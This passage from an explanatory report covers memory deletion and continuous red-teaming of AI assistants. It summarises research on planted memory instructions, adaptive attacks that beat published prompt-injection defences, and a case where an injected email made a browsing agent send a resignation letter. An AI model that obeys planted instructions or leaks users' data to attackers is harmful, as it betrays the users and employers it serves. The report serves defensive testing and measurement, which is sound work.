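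Small windows avoided most of the loss, and the agent answered slightly better with them even before forgetting anything. Ameur and colleagues think that a small model leaves out less when it has less to condense. They tested only models with up to 7 billion parameters, so the advantage might disappear with a stronger model that can summarise a whole session well. Small windows also made the model copy secrets word for word more often, in 68 of 71 cases compared with 60. Adopting them without LinEra could therefore make ordinary deletion slightly less effective.

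Existing products would need changes to benefit from LinEra. In a test with Mem0, which shows its model the last ten messages whenever it saves something, using LinEra to forget two of six messages destroyed 10 of the 11 memories. In a longer run with 60 messages, only 3 of 130 memories survived.

LinEra erases everything that came from a message, but the user may have revealed the same fact in others. If Ruth mentioned her dialysis in two messages and asks the assistant to forget only one, the other still contains it. LinEra also leaves supporting evidence that came from elsewhere, such as her hospital taxi bookings. In their first round of deletion, Zhang and colleagues removed the messages that stated each secret and everything derived from them, as LinEra does. Between 85% and 99% of the secrets could still be recovered from what the users had said elsewhere.

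## What does continuous adversarial testing find, and what can it prove?

In the deletion experiments, an assistant could appear to have forgotten a secret that its remaining memories still revealed. Ruth would never notice this failure in everyday use, and her employer probably wouldn't either. To find it, someone has to attack the assistant on purpose and check what leaks, which security teams call red teaming.

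### Why a fixed list of attacks goes stale

The easiest test is to replay a saved list of attacks before each release. This shows the developer whether a fixed vulnerability has returned. But the list records what worked against one version of the system, so it can miss vulnerabilities that later changes introduce.

If an assistant's model changes, replaying old attacks may not show whether it is safe. Das and colleagues tuned attack emails to an assistant that ran on GPT-5-mini and used Mem0 as its memory, and the emails worked in 85% of cases. When the assistant ran on the larger GPT-5, still with Mem0, the same emails never worked. A developer who only replayed them would have concluded that GPT-5 with Mem0 was safe. The researchers expect that emails tuned to GPT-5 would do better, but a full search for them cost too much.

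A prompt change can help one model and not another. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *After the Attacker Leaves*, told agents to treat their stored memories with caution. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, this cut the success rate of planted memories from 22% to zero. The instruction didn't protect the open model Qwen3-235B, where the rate rose from 53% to 72% (from 19 to 26 of 36 tasks), though that rise could be chance.

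The SPORE attack showed that whoever runs a tool can alter its replies at any time, even if the assistant's developer changes nothing.

### A test cycle for the office assistant

Suppose Ruth's employer wants to test the finance team's assistant. It sets up a copy with twelve invented employees, so that a successful attack exposes nobody, and works through six steps:

1. Plant canaries. Each invented employee gets several, for example one in a private note, one in a group chat and one in an email, so that a leak reveals where it came from.
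2. Attack across users and sessions. One tester plays Owen and asks about his colleagues. Another runs a tool that requests too much. A third emails a planted instruction, and the copy then handles weeks of simulated ordinary work before anyone raises the trigger topic.
3. Inspect the context before each call to the model, along with the tool calls, memory writes and answers.
4. Delete the canaries and probe again, through the chat and in the stored files, caches and backups.
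5. Fix what leaked, then rerun the old attacks, try new ones, and check that ordinary tasks still work.
6. Repeat the cycle after every change to the model, prompt, tools or memory software.

Some canaries should be random codes, which are easy to search for. Others should resemble ordinary facts, such as an invented dental appointment, which a summary is more likely to keep.

Testers can find faults by reading the model's context that they might miss by reading only its answers. Suppose a missing filter puts Ruth's canary in Owen's context on every run, but the model repeats it in only one of every 50 answers. A tester who reads the context will see the canary on the first run, while one who reads only the answers has a 67% chance (0.98²⁰) of not seeing it in 20 runs.

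Testing also has to continue when no user is present. Xu and colleagues studied an agent that wakes every 30 minutes and carries out the standing tasks in a file. An attacker who gets a task into that file can receive fresh data each time the agent wakes. With each of five models, the attacker's tasks that the agent had saved still ran at least three quarters of the time in the fifth session afterward. The results for the two models that best resisted planting are based on only one and three saved tasks.

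Where possible, fixed rules should decide whether an attack succeeded. Xu and colleagues check for the attacker's address in the agent's tool calls instead of asking a language model to judge, because the text of an attack could mislead a model that reads it. A person still needs to read a sample of the runs to catch paraphrases that the rules miss.

### Letting software search for attacks

Writing new attacks by hand for every version takes a lot of time and skill, so Das and colleagues had software tailor their attack emails.

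In each round, a language model writes eight variants of earlier emails. The software runs the assistant on each variant in a fresh environment, so memories from one attempt can't influence the next. It checks whether the private details reached the attacker, and a second model scores the attempt from 1 to 10 and explains what went wrong. Unlike a pass or fail, the score shows which failures came close. Better emails replace weaker ones, but the search keeps emails of different lengths and styles to avoid settling on one idea too early. The search stops at a perfect score or after 40 rounds, which allows at most 320 variants.

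The search develops each email on one case, and the four unseen test cases use different wording and personal details. Without these differences, an email that worked only on the sentence used to develop it could inflate the success rate.

A successful search proves that a vulnerability exists and gives the developer a specific case to fix. A failed search shows only that this method didn't find one in 320 attempts. A longer search or a patient person might.

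### Twelve defences that attackers learned to beat

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025; USENIX Security 2026), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences against injected instructions and attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules. In the original evaluations, attack success rates were near zero for most of these defences. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, they succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

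The table covers seven of the defences, which the researchers tested on 80 simulated office and travel scenarios from the AgentDojo benchmark. The first figure in each cell is the success rate of AgentDojo's standard attack, and the second is the success rate of an automated search similar to the one for attack emails.

| Defence | How it works | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30% → 100% | 0% → 75% |
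| Spotlighting | Marks outside text as untrusted | 28% → 99% | 0% → 47% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | 21% → 95% | 0% → 69% |
| Protect AI | Scans text with a separate model | 15% → 90% | 0% → 81% |
| PromptGuard | Scans text with a separate model | 26% → 94% | 0% → 75% |
| PIGuard | Scans text with a separate model | 0% → 71% | 0% → 49% |
| Model Armor | Scans text with a separate model | 28% → 90% | 0% → 56% |
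| MELON | Reruns the task without the user's request and compares tool calls | 0% → 89% | 0% → 71% |

GPT-5 Mini blocked the standard attack every time, even without a defence, so testing it with that attack couldn't show whether any defence helped. PIGuard resisted the search best, but with Gemini it lowered the agent's success rate on ordinary tasks from 74% to 39%.

The attackers had considerable resources, but nothing that requires a government's budget. The search could query the defended system up to 800 times per scenario, though successful searches usually needed far fewer queries, with medians between 13 and 110. For some of the other defences, the researchers trained an attacking model by trial and error, with 32 sessions of five attempts for each example. More than 500 people also competed for $20,000 in prizes.

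People did better than the search software in the 29 scenarios that both attempted. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69%. The comparison favours people, because hundreds of them took part and the search ran only once per scenario. But the best individual among those who tried all 29 still beat the search, with a success rate of 75%.

A low success rate per attempt gave little protection in the contest. In one task with Gemini 2.5 Pro, MELON cut the share of successful submissions from 11.1% to 0.4%, but contestants could keep submitting until one worked.

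These experiments used models from 2025 and didn't involve long-term memory. They are still relevant because developers use the same kinds of warnings and scanners to keep planted instructions out of the memory store. *The Attacker Moves Second* leaves out defences that fix the agent's plan before it reads any outside text, because the attacks would have failed by design in most scenarios. The same reasoning applies to defences that block a session from sending data once it has handled untrusted text. To test such defences, testers should look for a missing label or an unlisted tool instead of rewording the attack.

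### Following a planted memory through to repair

*MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) checks each attack at seven points, from the first memory write to the cleanup afterwards, because developers can't tell where to intervene if they know only whether an attack succeeded.

Each of the 310 cases starts with a clean memory. The agent meets the attacker's content during an ordinary task, for example in a file or something a user types. If the agent saves it, the software makes two copies of the poisoned memory. The agent uses one copy during a normal task that the planted memory could influence. With the other, it has to repair its memory without being told which entry is bad. The researchers ran every case on 24 combinations of model, memory software and agent program (the software that runs the model and its tools).

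| Checkpoint | Average rate | Share of |
|---|---|---|
| The agent writes to memory | 91.1% | All cases |
| The malicious content is in memory afterwards | 84.2% | All cases |
| The agent retrieves it in the later task | 76.1% | All cases |
| The agent follows it | 53.7% | All cases |
| The whole attack succeeds, including the intended harm | 50.3% | All cases |
| Repair removes the malicious content | 86.3% | Poisoned cases |
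| Repair keeps every legitimate memory it should | 62.5% | Poisoned cases |
| Repair does both | 56.1% | Poisoned cases |

The largest drop came when the agent decided whether to follow what it had retrieved. Xu and colleagues found instead that planting the memory was the bigger obstacle, and that most models usually acted on it once it was in place. The studies used different agents and attacks, and some of MemSecBench's malicious content came from the user's side of the conversation, which an agent has more reason to trust. Developers therefore need to measure each stage in their own systems before deciding which to strengthen.

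When repair failed, it was mostly because the agent removed too much. In about 30% of poisoned cases, the agent removed the malicious content but also lost a legitimate memory. If Ruth asked the assistant to clean up after an attack, it might delete the forwarding instruction and also forget which mornings she can't work. A repair test should include a list of memories the agent must keep.

The results also show why a developer should test again after changing the software around the model. These are the rates for GPT-5.5 with two agent programs, OpenClaw and Hermes:

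| Memory software | OpenClaw: attack succeeded | OpenClaw: fully repaired | Hermes: attack succeeded | Hermes: fully repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in files | 57% | 88% | 60% | 51% |
| Mem0 | 44% | 86% | 61% | 62% |
| Mem0 with a graph | 41% | 87% | 59% | 35% |
| A-MEM | 54% | 93% | 47% | 24% |

A-MEM had the best repair rate with OpenClaw and the worst with Hermes. Attacks were less successful against Mem0 than against built-in files with OpenClaw, but not with Hermes. No memory software was safest throughout, so results from one combination of agent and memory software are a poor guide to another. Each case ran only once per combination, so small differences could be due to chance, but a gap as wide as 93% to 24% could not.

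The 50.3% includes harms other than leaks, such as payments to the wrong account, so it isn't a leak rate. Chen and colleagues also wrote the attacks in advance and did not tune them to each system, so the figure isn't a worst case. A language model judged all but one of the checkpoints, and it agreed with human reviewers about 91% of the time.

### What developers publish about their own tests

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes continuous testing of an agent that operates a web browser for the user. OpenAI trained a language model to attack the agent. This model can try an attack in a simulator, read the agent's reasoning and actions, and revise the attack before submitting it. It has an advantage over outside attackers, who can't see the agent's reasoning.

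In one attack it found, the user asked the agent for an out-of-office reply, but an email in the inbox made the agent send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive instead. OpenAI trained the agent to resist newly discovered attacks and released the new version to all Atlas users. It also uses the findings to improve its monitoring and other safeguards. The company still doubts that anyone will ever fully solve prompt injection.

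Google DeepMind (2025) similarly built an automated system that continuously attacks Gemini, because finding weaknesses by hand is slow. According to SecurityWeek, the company then trained Gemini 2.5 on attacks from its automated testing. Gavish (2026), writing for Google's security team in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, says that indirect prompt injection isn't a problem you can solve once and then ignore.

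These accounts give little evidence of how much the fixes helped. OpenAI gives no attack success rate from before or after its update. SecurityWeek reports that adapting attacks to Gemini 2.0's defences raised their success rate in 16 of 24 cases, but that compares two kinds of attack, not the same system before and after a fix. Neither account measures leaks from long-term memory. MemClaw's developers did publish a repeat test after fixing the lookup flaw they had found by probing.

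The most useful report would give three attack success rates: for the original attacks before the fix, for the same attacks after it, and for new attacks developed against the fixed system. The third rate is necessary because a fix may stop only the attacks it was built for, as Pulipaka and colleagues found when they adapted their attacks to an improved warning.

Finding a vulnerability doesn't protect anyone until someone fixes it. MemClaw's developers fixed theirs by the next day, but the image channel SpAIware used still worked in ChatGPT's macOS app more than a year after Rehberger first reported it.

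### Logs of memory changes

Tests on a copy can't reveal whether someone has already attacked the real assistant. The employer needs a record of what happened to the real assistant's memory to find that out.

Microsoft records each update to its workplace assistant's memory in the customer's audit log. Security staff can search these events, combine them with other records and set up alerts. For Ruth's assistant, an alert might flag any memory saved soon after the assistant opened an email from outside the company. A planted instruction may stay inactive for weeks until something triggers it, so the staff could have time to remove it before it makes the assistant send anything.

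Microsoft aims to trace the whole path from the content the assistant read, through what it saved to memory, to the effect on later conversations. The feature it describes as available today is narrower and shows when a memory changed. Microsoft doesn't say how many attacks the feature catches or how many false alarms it produces.

A log of changes would also miss leaks that don't change the memory, such as a reply that mentions dialysis in a group chat. If the log includes the text of each memory, it becomes another copy that has to be deleted. Mem0's history of changes kept deleted secrets this way.

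### What zero leaks can show

Suppose the employer runs *n* tests and no canary gets out. If the true chance of a leak in each test is *p*, and the tests are independent, the probability of a completely clean result is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*.

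| Tests without a leak | Upper bound on the leak rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 15% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

Even a 0.3% attack success rate may be too high if attackers can try repeatedly. At that rate, someone who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, and sending 1,000 emails costs very little.

The bound is weaker when the tests resemble one another. Each attack success rate that Das and colleagues report comes from 60 runs, but these consist of 20 cases run three times each. If repeats of a case tend to give the same result, they add little information. A standard correction replaces *n* with

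*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

where *m* is the number of runs per case and *ρ* measures how closely they agree, from 0 for unrelated runs to 1 for identical results. With *m* = 3, the 60 runs count as 60 when *ρ* = 0, as 30 when *ρ* = 0.5 and as 20 when *ρ* = 1. The upper bound for a clean result rises from 5% to 10% and then 15%. Every rate in their results table is a multiple of 5%, as it would be with 20 separate results, so the repeats may have added very little. The four cases for each topic also share one attack email, which makes even the 20 less than fully independent.

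Xu and colleagues allow for this by calculating uncertainty from whole tasks, however many sessions each one includes. GPT-5.4 acted on planted memories in 3 of 36 tasks (8.3%), with a 95% interval of 0% to 18%. Their method repeatedly redraws tasks from the observed results, so it can't put a useful limit on a result of zero, because every redraw would also be zero. The 3/*n* bound is better for a result of zero, where *n* is the number of separate tasks.

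Changing the assistant also weakens the evidence from earlier tests. If 1,000 clean tests are split equally across ten versions, the current version has passed only 100, and those tests alone put the upper bound on its leak rate at 3%. The earlier results are still some evidence if the changes were minor, but MemSecBench shows that replacing one component can greatly change the outcome.

A bigger weakness is that the bound applies only to attacks like those tested. With GPT-5 Mini and no defence, AgentDojo's standard attack never succeeded. Zero successes in 80 independent scenarios would put the upper bound just under 4%, yet the adaptive search in *The Attacker Moves Second* succeeded 75% of the time. Thousands more runs of the standard attack would have lowered the bound, widening the gap between it and what an adaptive attacker could achieve.
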